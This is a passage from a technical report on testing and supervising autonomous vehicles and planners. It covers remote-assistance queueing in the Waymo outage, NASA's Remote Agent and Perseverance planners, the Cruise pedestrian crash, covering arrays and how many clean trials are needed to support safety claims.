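These findings fit the pattern Wickens cited in defence of levels, that more automation improves routine performance but leaves people worse at coping when the automation fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues had found this pattern when they combined 18 experiments from different fields in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation also tended to reduce people's workload, but they understood the situation less well.

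The harm was most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. A van makes this move when it proposes a detour rather than only marking the closed street on a map. The software selects the plan under both consent and exception, so choosing consent does not avoid the problem.

Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among experienced operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear control room but did not find it (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). A pattern found in laboratories may not apply to control-room operators, because they have long training and detailed procedures, whereas many laboratory participants learn a task the same day.

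Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test because it used an unsuitable kind of automation, had no measure of routine performance and may have been too small to detect the effect. If they are right, the experiment does not settle whether the trade-off holds for skilled crews. Designers of vehicle control rooms have little reason to assume that their rooms closely resemble either setting, so they need to test their own staff.

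A test of how well operators review plans has to include bad ones. If the planner makes no mistakes during a trial, an operator who approves everything will get a perfect score. Testers can insert faulty proposals and count how many the operator stops, but the frequency of those proposals matters. In the study by Rebensky and colleagues, about one label in twelve was wrong, which gave people a reason to keep looking. A dispatcher who sees one bad detour in a thousand may behave differently.

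### How many vehicles one person can supervise

The number of vehicles one person can manage depends heavily on how much the vehicles do on their own. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite one study in which operators managed up to 12 highly autonomous cruise missiles, and another that put the limit at about five combat drones.

A simple estimate divides the time a vehicle can run without help by the time each intervention takes. This leaves out the time that vehicles spend waiting. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a 2008 paper by Cummings and Mitchell, identifies three causes of waiting:

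- the operator needs time to get back into a vehicle's situation and deal with it
- other vehicles are ahead in the queue
- the operator has not noticed that the vehicle needs help

Including these delays cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mostly because of the third cause. Even under management by exception, which should shorten queues, the prediction fell by 36%. A company that expected one person to manage 15 vehicles might find that they could manage only five, or nine or ten under management by exception.

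### When a whole fleet asks at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at its peak, and driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. Requests for confirmation rose sharply and a backlog formed, so some cars waited for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service in the area, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

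The average number of people kept busy is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each request takes. In an invented example, 1,000 vehicles send a total of 10 requests a minute and each request takes 30 seconds, which keeps an average of 10 × 0.5 = 5 people busy. With fewer than 5 people, a backlog would grow.

Five people would not be enough in practice, because requests arrive unevenly. On an ordinary day, a vehicle would wait about 18 seconds on average with six people and less than two seconds with eight, if requests arrive at random and vary in length as standard queueing formulas assume.

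A tenfold surge brings 100 requests a minute, which takes 50 people to handle. If 20 are on shift, they can answer 40 a minute, so the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 vehicles are waiting, and the last in the queue will wait another 15 minutes. Even if the surge ends then, 10 new requests still arrive each minute, so the staff can reduce the backlog by only 30 a minute and need 20 minutes to clear it.

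The standard formulas assume that each vehicle's request is independent of the others, but a power cut makes hundreds of vehicles send the same request at once. The harm from waiting also grows with the number of vehicles that wait. One taxi stopped at a junction delays a few drivers, but dozens can block the streets that remote staff are trying to route other taxis through.

Switching from consent, where a person must approve each crossing, to exception, where a car crosses unless a person vetoes it within a time limit, would have kept the cars moving. But as the backlog grew, people would have checked fewer crossings, leaving little or no human supervision when conditions were worst.

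Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The company called the old confirmation requests a precaution from its early deployment. Dropping some of them may remove a useful check, depending on how often remote staff answered no, but Waymo's account gives no figure for that. If staff almost always said yes, the requests mainly caused delay, but if they regularly stopped a car from crossing at a bad moment, testers need to show that the new software would have waited too.

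### A wrong answer in Austin

Remote staff can also answer promptly but wrongly. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

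This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives no probable cause. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the worker replied. The report does not explain why the worker said no, and it would be premature to blame the other traffic, the video or a lack of attention.

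The vehicle's first action was correct and the remote worker's answer undid it, whereas human approval is meant to catch the vehicle's mistakes. Waymo's design allows a car to reject a remote worker's advice, but this car accepted it. Tests of remote assistance should therefore include wrong answers from the person as well as wrong proposals from the vehicle.

The Board documented a remote worker's answer only for this incident, so that answer can't explain the others. Austin school officials counted at least 19 cases of Waymo cars breaking the law around school buses, according to *School Bus Fleet*. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. Reuters reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most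 of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. For each incident, investigators need to know whether the car asked for help, what the remote worker could see and how the car used the answer.

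## Judging whether a plan the vehicle made itself is right

A tester who sends the delivery van to a closed street must then decide whether its detour was right. The rule or procedure for deciding this is called a test oracle. For a vehicle that follows a script, the script is the oracle. If it requires a left turn at the post office and the van goes straight on, the van has failed. When the van plans its own detour, no script gives the right answer in advance. Several streets may be acceptable, and the best one may depend on traffic that changed as the van was turning.

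### Why the requirement is hard to write

The Department of Defense uses a robot arm as an example of engineers trying to specify the right plan in advance. The arm has to pick up a tool without hitting anything else in its workspace. Systems engineers who don't specialise in autonomy often write one of two bad requirements for this task.

Rules for the arm's behaviour may be so detailed that they leave its designer nothing to design. Such rules can contradict each other. "The arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool" cannot both hold, because a tool is an object. The rules can also have loopholes. If the arm only has to avoid the objects on a list, it may knock over a cup that isn't on it.

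The engineers may instead delete everything about autonomy because they consider it untestable, and keep only a broad statement such as "the arm shall pick up tools safely". A designer cannot tell from this what to build, and a tester cannot tell whether a light touch against the bench counts as a failure.

The Department traces part of the problem to assumptions that people normally leave unstated. The van's designer and testers need an explicit rule that it must keep out of a hospital's ambulance bay, which a human driver would know without being told.

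One approach is to set limits on the results but not on the movements. For example, the arm might have to grip the tool within 30 seconds, touch nothing else with more than a set force, and stop if it exceeds that force. A tester can check this from the force sensor's record, whichever path the arm took, but someone still has to choose the force limit.

### Substitutes for a reference answer

Testers can reject a bad plan without knowing the best one. Every detour a delivery van plans has to avoid closed streets, obey one-way signs and leave enough charge to reach the depot. A van that stays parked satisfies all of these rules, so testers also need rules about the task, such as "every parcel is delivered or reported as undeliverable". Other rules compare two plans. If a tester closes one more street on the same map and the detour the planner chose as shortest becomes shorter, the planner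 missed a better route the first time.

An automatic plan checker is a program that tests a finished plan against a set of rules. Checking a plan is much easier than making one. Finding a good order for 80 deliveries is hard, but a simple program can confirm that the plan includes all 80 addresses and that the van reaches the pharmacy before closing time. People can inspect a program that simple, but it checks only the rules somebody thought of.

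Testers can also compare the plan with one from a second planner. Suppose the van's planner has half a second and finds a nine-minute detour, while a slower program with an hour to search finds one that takes seven minutes. The difference shows how much the time limit lengthened the detour. If both programs use the same outdated map, however, both plans may include the same street that no longer exists, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

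Testers can instead judge the vehicle's plan against human performance. The Department of Defense suggests using existing proficiency standards for human operators, but acknowledges that suitable standards may not exist and that some need an expert to interpret them. Two good dispatchers may choose different streets, so a difference between the van's plan and a dispatcher's is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the van made a mistake.

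A plan can obey every rule and still be poor, which is why testers also score its quality. A useful score separates bad planning from bad information. Let C be the time a route really takes:

C(chosen) − C(ideal) = [C(chosen) − C(informed)] + [C(informed) − C(ideal)]

The informed route is the one a perfect planner would have picked from the van's own information, and the ideal route is the best one in reality. Suppose the van's detour took 12 minutes, the best route on its map would have taken 9, and a route through a gate missing from the map would have taken 7. The detour took five minutes longer than the ideal route, with three of those minutes due to the planner's choice and two due to the missing gate.

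Scores for single plans also don't reveal when a vehicle keeps switching between good plans without making progress. If two detours take about the same time, each new traffic estimate may make the other one look a few seconds faster, and the van may turn round four times. To detect this, a tester has to score the whole trip, for instance by calculating the percentage of re-plans that were needless, meaning that they neither followed a new event nor saved at least a minute.

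### The planner on Deep Space 1

NASA had to solve the oracle problem for Remote Agent, the software aboard the Deep Space 1 probe. On 17 May 1999 its planner became the first automatic planner to work in interplanetary space, according to *Planning at 96 Million Kilometers from Earth* (Muscettola, 2000). The planner turned goals, such as firing the ion engine or photographing asteroids for navigation, into a timed list of activities, which the probe carried out without anyone reviewing it first.

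*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) explains that a planner can fail by producing a wrong plan or by producing no plan within the time limit. A trivial program could detect a missing plan, but the testers needed a definition of a correct plan to detect a wrong one.

The planner contained a model of what the spacecraft could and could not do. Testing the plans only against this model would have shown whether the planner followed it, but not whether the model was correct. The team therefore wrote a small, separate set of requirements in formal logic and asked spacecraft engineers to review English translations of them. A program then checked every plan against the requirements.

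The team did use the planner's own model for a narrower purpose, which was to catch cases where the search software broke the model's constraints. A typical constraint has the form

A → B ∧ R(A, B),

which means that if the plan contains activity A, it must also contain activity B, and the two must have the time relation R. For the van, A could be "open the cargo door", B "hold the parking brake on", and R "B starts before A and ends after it".

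The tests and the development work around them turned up 193 faults:

| Type of fault | Number |
|---|---|
| No plan within the time limit | 33 |
| Incorrect plan | 51 |
| Interface with other software | 52 |
| Planning engine | 57 |

Running and analysing 289 test cases took six working weeks. The checking programs could report that a plan had failed but not why, so a person had to work out the cause. In a typical round of tests, finding the causes took two or three days for incorrect plans and eight to ten days for missing ones. Missing plans took longer because an incorrect plan at least contains the step that breaks the rule.

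In flight, a missing plan would have been the less serious failure, because the probe could wait indefinitely in a safe idle state while the planner tried again.

The planner made no errors during the experiment. Smith and colleagues don't treat this as proof that their oracle was complete, because the requirements may have had gaps, the English translations may not have matched the logic, and they had no objective measure of the planner's reliability.

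### Correct plans and a program that stopped

When Remote Agent failed in flight, the fault was in the executive, the program that carried out the plans. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues had examined an early version of part of the executive with a model checker in 1997, as they describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. A model checker explores every order in which the steps of simultaneous tasks can occur and reports any order that breaks a stated property. One property was that a task must release everything it has locked before it ends.

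The researchers first had to reduce about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model by hand, which took 12 person-weeks. Each search then took 20 seconds or less. They found five errors, four of which arose when tasks interrupted each other at the wrong moment. The developers acknowledged that ordinary tests would probably have missed them.

Remote Agent took control of the probe at 11:04 on a Monday morning in May 1999. It had achieved 70% of its objectives when, at about seven the next morning, the staff on Earth noticed that it had not carried out a command. The executive had stopped, although the rest of Remote Agent and the spacecraft were healthy. Two tasks were waiting for each other, a condition known as deadlock:

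1. One task checked for a new signal from the other, found none, and was about to go to sleep until a signal arrived.
2. Before it was asleep, the other task sent the signal.
3. The first task went to sleep without registering the signal.
4. The other task waited for a reply that only the sleeping task could send.

The programmers should have made the check and the start of the wait a single uninterruptible step, called a critical section. One of the errors from the 1997 study had the same pattern, but the developers had not corrected this one because they wrote the faulty code after the study, in a part of the executive it did not cover. More than 300 hours of ground tests had not produced the deadlock, which required very unlikely timing.

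The team found the cause by Tuesday afternoon, and on Friday a six-hour run completed the remaining objectives. The team also wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it to the probe. They judged that it had not been tested enough and that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

That weekend, Havelund and colleagues tried to find the error without being told where it was. One group picked out about 700 lines of suspicious code, and another modelled them and found the deadlock by Sunday morning. The test was not completely blind, because they knew the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and they recognised the pattern from 1997. The result shows that a model checker can confirm a suspicion quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the checker would have found the error with no clues.

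No plan checker could have caught this failure, however good its rules, because the plans were correct.

### Earth Observing One and the ground team's answers

The planner on NASA's Earth Observing One satellite took over work that people had done for three years, so its testers could compare its plans with human ones. The software could detect an event such as a volcanic eruption in the satellite's data and schedule more observations of it. In *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (2004), Cichy, Chien and colleagues gave the planner past requests from scientists and compared its commands with those the ground team had sent for the same requests.

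If the planner put two commands in a different order, for example, its model might lack a constraint that the ground team knew about. The developers corrected the model and repeated the comparison until the differences were resolved. They also compared their software's predictions with the measurements the satellite had sent back at the time.

Old requests could not show how the planner would behave in new situations, so the team added simulated weeks in which the spacecraft's state changed unexpectedly. The testers checked whether the plans were consistent with the software's internal models, whether the commands stayed within the spacecraft's limits, and whether the models described those limits correctly. Time was short, and they gave priority to safety. They could tolerate a missed observation but not a command that endangered the spacecraft, so they seldom had to decide whether a plan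 was the best for science.

The software that carried out the plans ran its own checks before issuing commands, and the developers generated some of these checks automatically from the planner's model. An example in Cichy and colleagues' paper suggests a weakness in this method. The comments in the example say an instrument's cover must be open during calibration, but the planner's model requires "closed", and so does the check derived from it. This may be a misprint or an odd label in the satellite's data. If it were a real error, the automatic check would have repeated it, and only a person or a separately written requirement could have caught it.

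### Perseverance, which revises its own schedule

The planner on NASA's Perseverance rover has controlled most of the rover's activities on Mars since 5 October 2023. People on Earth still choose the activities, their priorities and the time windows for them. The planner sets the exact times for the activities, for warming up the motors and for letting the rover sleep to save energy. Earlier rovers followed fixed timetables with generous margins, and a study of the Curiosity rover found that its activities took 28% less time than allotted on average.

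The planner takes the activities in order of priority, puts each one in a suitable gap and never goes back to try a different arrangement. Its designers chose this method to save computing time, even though it sometimes misses the best schedule. The method also lets testers work out by hand the schedule the planner should produce for a small example.

*In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes many such examples. In one, the planner had 20 activities but was allowed to consider only 10 at a time. The permitted time for one of the top ten had already passed. If the planner correctly ignored that activity, the eleventh should appear in the first schedule, and it did.

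Another test used a chain of activities like those in a drive. Activity C could start only if A had succeeded and B had finished. Activities D and E could each go ahead even if the activity before it had been dropped. An engineer made A fail, and the planner dropped C but still carried out D and E, as intended. Testers can test the van the same way by making one delivery fail and predicting which later stops should remain.

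Tests of the planner's first release against 154 requirements revealed 57 anomalies. Several of the critical ones involved heating, where the planner has to coordinate with other software and temperatures are hard to predict. The team also adapted hundreds of real plans from Perseverance's first years on Mars and ran them in simulation with the new planner in control.

*Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) contrasts the rover's tests with those for the satellite Earth Observing One, which relied mainly on complete mission scenarios. Scenarios alone were not enough for the rover because its surroundings vary more and its activities are less predictable. The team first tested each capability separately, then ran the planner in three short trials on Mars before it took over.

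To avoid needless re-planning, the rover makes a new schedule only at certain moments, such as when it wakes, when an activity fails or when one ends much earlier or later than expected. Small delays only shift start times. How often the planner can run is also limited, so that the rover's other software has enough computing time. By early 2025 the rover had made between 5 and 55 schedules per Martian day.

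According to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025), the planner had run 10,688 scheduling cycles over 656 Martian days by 25 September 2025, and no anomaly had forced the operators to return to fixed timetables. In an informal analysis of more than 300 days, the rover completed 96% of the optional activities, which it does only if it has energy and time to spare. By December 2025 the planner had been used for more than 700 Martian days, with an average of 16 revisions a day (Chien, 2026, *Trusted AI on Mars*).

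This is a long record for a planner whose individual schedules nobody approves, but it comes from the team that built the planner. The planner's freedom is also limited, since it can move a drive to a later hour but doesn't choose the destination.

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the rover also drove a total of roughly 400 metres along routes planned by AI on Earth. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, to study orbital images and height maps and write a list of waypoints, R&D World reported. Before sending a route to Mars, the engineers ran it through a simulation of the rover that checked more than 500,000 variables.

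These routes took effect only after people had checked and sent them, which is management by consent. The engineers had time to run a detailed simulation as their oracle, whereas the on-board planner has to produce a schedule in about a minute at most. The simulation's accuracy still depends on its terrain data, and soft ground may look firm in a picture from orbit. In 2009 the Spirit rover became stuck in soft soil, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it.

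### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A plan can also be reasonable given the vehicle's information but have disastrous results. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of the taxi's response.

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the taxi correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the impact. It had slowed slightly by the time it hit her, and its software then lost track of her. Carrier Management (2024) reported that most of her body was out of view of the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and that one of the wheels ran over her before the car stopped.

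The software classified the frontal impact as a side collision, for which its planned response was to pull over. The car dragged the woman forward about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour. The software also failed to register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors. A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

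After a minor collision from the side, pulling over is sensible because it gets the car out of traffic. A plan checker that used the car's own description of the scene would probably have approved that plan, since the description did not include the person under the car. The checker would have needed information from another source to recognise that the plan was wrong.

Cruise's remote staff had some of that information but little chance to use it. One saw the pedestrian land on the front of the car and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over, according to interview notes quoted by The Autopian, a car news site. At 7.7 miles per hour, a car covers 20 feet in less than two seconds. In the take-over studies, people at the wheel needed an average of 2.7 seconds to take control.

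According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that the car would have stayed where it was with the update. A car might stay where it is because it classifies the collision correctly or because it responds more cautiously when the classification is uncertain. Testers would have to examine these improvements separately.

### Testing each stage

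The Department of Defense wants testers to examine separately how a vehicle observes, orients (works out what its sensor data mean), decides and acts, the same four activities that NASA's engineers graded for their crewed spacecraft. For the Cruise car, the stages and some possible tests look like this:

| Stage | What happened | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | A side camera captured the woman's legs | Place a dummy partly under a car and check which sensors register it |
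| Orient | The software lost track of her and misclassified the impact and the lane | Replay recordings of collisions and compare the software's description with the facts |
| Decide | It selected a pull-over | Give the planner correct, incomplete and false descriptions of a collision |
| Act | The car drove forward and stopped | Check that the car follows the planned path and can stop at once |

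The main fault in the Cruise crash was in orientation, as in the Uber crash in Tempe, where the software kept reclassifying a woman crossing the road. The decision stage also deserves scrutiny, because a pedestrian who had been directly in front of the Cruise car disappeared from its data at the moment of an impact. A more cautious planner could have treated this as a reason to stay still, whatever type of collision the software reported.

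The Department warns that testing each stage with perfect inputs can make a vehicle look better than it is. Suppose a planner chooses the right response to 99% of collisions when it receives a correct description and to 20% when the description is wrong. A tester who gave the planner only correct descriptions would report 99%. But if the orient stage describes 90% of collisions correctly, the whole vehicle responds correctly in about 91% of cases (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.20).

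Components that each pass their own tests can still fail in combination, and a small delay in one stage can cause a large error in another. Testers therefore also need to run the stages together, with realistic noise and delays. They must separately choose which collisions to simulate.

### Recording how the vehicle reached its decision

An investigator can't find the stage that failed from video of the vehicle alone. The Department of Defense recommends cognitive instrumentation, which means recording the vehicle's internal data during tests and in operation. This data includes sensor readings, the software's description of the surroundings and the steps that led to a decision. These records can help distinguish a programming error from a faulty sensor, an unsuitable algorithm or too little training data.

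Suppose the van turns into a closed street. Someone watching from the pavement can't tell which step went wrong, so the tester has to check the log. If the log lists the street as open, the fault is in observing or orienting. If it lists the street as closed and the planner chose it anyway, the fault is in deciding. If the planner chose another street, the van didn't carry out its plan.

To check whether the van's description of the street was accurate, testers need a record independent of the van's log, such as footage from a camera on the test track or a survey of where the barriers stood. From the log alone, the Cruise crash could look like a side collision followed by the correct response to one.

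The Department admits that instrumentation adds complexity, can be expensive to build in, and may produce more data than anyone can analyse. It also acknowledges that instrumentation may not be enough to make the decisions of AI-based components understandable. In 2025 the Department also noted a lack of tools and resources for this kind of recording.

To reduce the amount of data, Perseverance sends a summary of each schedule to Earth, where a diagnostic program reruns the planner from the same starting conditions to reconstruct every step, as Reich and Chien describe. This works only if the planner behaves identically the second time. Remote Agent's planner made some choices at random, but its testers could repeat a run by setting the number that started the random sequence. A car whose planner draws random starting points for its trajectories would have to record the same kind of number,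 along with its exact software version, for anyone to reproduce the plan it drove.

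## Choosing the situations to test and counting the evidence

Besides judging whether a detour is good, a tester has to choose the conditions in which to test the van. Light, rain, the age of the map and the number of people on the pavement could all affect what it does. The Department of Defense lists dozens of such conditions for autonomous vehicles and estimates that they could easily combine in billions to trillions of ways.

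Ten conditions with three values each, such as dawn, noon and night for the light, give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Testing each combination for half an hour on a test track would take more than three years of continuous testing. With 20 conditions there are about 3.5 billion combinations, and with 26 about 2.5 trillion.

Coverage is how much of this range the tests have sampled. It differs from code coverage, which is the share of a program's code that runs during a test. A drive on one sunny afternoon might run every line of the van's planner but would not test it in rain.

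### Covering every pair of conditions

Many faults appear when just one or two conditions occur together, so a tester can try to include every pair of values instead of every full combination. NIST gives an example with four conditions that have two values each. Testing every combination takes 16 tests, but five are enough to include every pair. For the van, the five tests could be:

| Test | Light | Road | Flag worker | Map |
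|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Absent | Up to date |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Present | Out of date |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Present | Out of date |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Absent | Out of date |
| 5 | Night | Wet | Present | Up to date |

Any two values from different columns, such as a wet road and an up-to-date map, occur together in at least one test. But no test has a dry road at night with no flag worker, so the tester would miss a fault that occurs only when all three conditions are present.

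Mathematicians call such a table a covering array. Ten conditions with three values each have 405 pairs of values. The smallest array that includes them all has 14 tests, according to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Meagher, Naserasr and colleagues, 2019). Fourteen tests chosen at random would miss about 78 pairs on average. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) shows that 45 tests are enough to include every combination of values for any three conditions, even when there are 12 such conditions.

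These savings are only useful if few faults depend on many conditions at once. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a web server in which about 40% of failures depended on a single value and almost 90% on three or fewer. NIST puts the maximum at six for most software. These results come from ordinary programs, and a planner that contains a trained network may not follow the same pattern.

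Testers can also use the method in reverse, to measure the coverage of past driving. If the logs from a month of deliveries contain 340 of the 405 pairs, the van has covered 84% of them, and testers can arrange the missing 65 on a track. NIST (2022) is developing measures of this kind because it considers the existing ones "terribly inadequate" for many of the problems with autonomous systems.

### Searching for the edge of safe behaviour

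A covering array includes only the values that somebody chose. If testers place the barrier 10, 30 and 50 metres ahead, they learn nothing directly about how the vehicle behaves at 17 metres. Such gaps matter more with machine learning, because small changes in the input often cause chaotic changes in behaviour, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*.

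Boundary testing uses the results so far to choose the next test, and concentrates on conditions where a small change alters the vehicle's behaviour. Suppose that in simulation the van stops safely if the barrier comes into view 50 metres ahead, but hits it at 10 metres. The search program tries 30 metres next. If the van stops, the program tries 20, and if it crashes, 40. After six of these runs, the tester knows the boundary to within about 0.6 metres, whereas evenly spaced tests would need about 60 runs for the same precision.

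Halving the distance like this can mislead if there is more than one boundary. The van might brake in time at 25 metres, try to steer around the barrier at 35 and hit it, and brake in time again at 45. Search programs therefore need to start from many scattered points. They also need a good simulator. The Department of Defense suggests using the boundaries these programs find to choose where to test the real vehicle.

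A program can also search for traffic situations that cause disturbing changes of plan. It could make small changes to the surrounding traffic and keep those that increase the distance between the old and new trajectories, using Cavaleri and colleagues' measure of that distance as the score. A large change of plan is not necessarily bad, so testers would still need an oracle to judge the results.

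The number of failures found in this way is not a failure rate, because the program selects situations to find crashes. If a search finds 40 crashes in 1,000 runs, it doesn't mean that the van crashes in 4% of trips.

### Random conditions and the limits of a simulator

In randomised simulation, a program picks the conditions at random within set ranges and runs thousands of tests. It can produce combinations nobody thought of, but it is inefficient at finding rare failures. If only one of the 59,049 combinations makes the van fail, 1,000 random runs have a 1.7% chance of including it. A 95% chance would take about 177,000 runs.

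Someone also has to choose the range for each condition. If the heaviest rain in the simulator is a steady shower, more runs will never produce a cloudburst. If the program picks each condition independently, it may put snow on the road on a hot afternoon, and engineers could waste days on a failure that cannot happen.

The Department of Defense regards simulation as a way to complement live tests, not replace them. It wants testers to run the vehicle's actual software in the simulator when practical, and to compare both the average and the variation of the results with those from physical tests.

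Suppose the van takes 12 metres to stop on average, both in the simulator and on the track, but the standard deviation is 0.2 metres in the simulator and 1 metre on the track. If a barrier comes into view 14 metres ahead and stopping distances follow a normal distribution, the simulated van practically never hits it, but the real van does about 2.3% of the time. A million simulations without a collision therefore don't show that the van would collide less than once in a million times on the street.

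Testers can mix real and simulated elements. The Department of Defense calls real systems in real places "live", simulations that often include a human operator "virtual", and fully modelled systems "constructive". A test might put the real van on an empty track, feed a simulated cyclist into its sensor data, and give a real dispatcher 40 simulated vans to supervise at the same time. This recreates the dispatcher's workload on a bad day without putting a real cyclist at risk.

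The Department recommends starting with mostly constructive tests and adding virtual and live elements as the vehicle matures. Engineers can also try the planning software on cheaper vehicles first. For a military aircraft, they might move from a simulation to a small drone and then to the X-62A, a modified fighter used for research, before installing the software in the aircraft it is meant for.

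Connecting the elements is difficult. If data about the simulated cyclist reaches the van's software a tenth of a second late, a van travelling at 30 kilometres per hour has already moved 0.8 metres, so the test result reflects the delay as well as the planner's performance.

### How re-planning changes the test

Testing is simplest when the tester sets the conditions and the vehicle responds once. A van that re-plans determines some of those conditions itself. At the closed street, the tester controls the light, the barrier and the traffic, but the van then picks a detour, which may take it past a school, through a market or up to a second closure.

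The number of possible trips grows with each choice. If the van can take any of three exits at ten junctions in a row, it has 59,049 possible routes, the same number as the combinations of ten conditions. Combining the routes with the conditions gives about 3.5 billion trips. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, say the contents of the system's memory also multiply the possibilities. A van that remembers an earlier closure may choose differently from one that has just left the depot.

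An early choice by the vehicle can also leave gaps in a carefully designed set of tests. Suppose one test calls for a flag worker at the fourth junction in the rain. If the van turns off at the second junction, that combination never occurs, so the tester has to calculate coverage from the van's log instead of the test plan.

Replaying recorded drives has a similar limit. A tester can run an updated planner on the camera pictures from an old trip and check which way it turns. But if it turns left where the van turned right, the recording has no pictures from the street on the left, and the tester needs a simulator to generate them before the test can continue.

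Testers can quickly reach situations that arise late in a trip by starting the test partway through, with a half-empty battery, a rearranged delivery list and a detour already under way. They then have to check that the van could really get into that state. Otherwise the test may produce a failure that never occurs in service, or miss the combinations of conditions that the van's own choices make common.

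### How many clean trials are enough

Carefully chosen tests are good at finding faults, but a claim about how often a vehicle fails needs statistics. Suppose a van fails in each trial with probability p. The chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs this chance to be no greater than 1 − C. The smallest suitable number of trials is therefore

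n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up. For a failure rate of 1% and 95% confidence, this gives 299 clean trials. A van that fails 1% of the time or more has less than a 5% chance of completing them all.

Good vans can easily fail this test. A van that fails in only 0.5% of trials, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of completing all 299 without a failure. A tester can plan for this by allowing one failure in 473 trials or two in 628, but has to choose which of these rules to use before testing starts.

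Restarting the count after each failure and reporting only the last, clean run would be misleading. A van that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of a clean run on each attempt, but about a 40% chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts.

The formula also requires independent trials. If a tester runs the van ten times at each of 30 closures and the result at a given closure is always the same, the 300 runs contain only 30 independent results. If there are no failures, the tester can conclude that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, but not that it is below 1%. Repeating a simulation with the same random numbers adds no evidence.

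The tester must also define what counts as one trial, such as a day or a single re-plan. If the van re-plans 20 times a day and each re-plan independently has a 1% chance of failing, about 18% of days will include a failure. A failure rate below 1% would therefore be reassuring per day but not per re-plan.

The trials must also be representative of real use. Suppose the van fails at 0.1% of simple closures and 5% of confusing ones. If 1% of the closures in the trials are confusing, but 20% of those on the van's actual routes are, its expected failure rate is about 0.15% in the trials and 1.1% on the routes, about seven times as high.

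Testers can't simply put the results of a boundary search or a covering array into the formula, because they chose those situations for being difficult or different. They can instead estimate the failure rate for each type of situation, multiply each rate by how often that type occurs in service, and add up the results. This works only if they know how often each type occurs, which is hard to find out before the vehicle enters service.

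### The 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this formula to driverless cars, which had covered few miles by then. They treated each mile as a trial and a death as a failure. Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. With p = 1.09 / 100,000,000 and 95% confidence, n is about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

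This is the minimum, because any death raises the mileage needed. With one death, the cars would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and with two, about 578 million.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20%. If x people die, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly 1.96/√x as a share of the rate. Setting this to 0.2 gives 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries and crashes are more common, so they need fewer miles:

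| What the miles would show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

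The last row also accounts for the risk of missing a real improvement by chance. Its 11 billion miles give the test an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 20%. Detecting an improvement of only 5% would take 215 billion miles. The human death rate also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matched human drivers at the start of a long test might be worse than them by the end.

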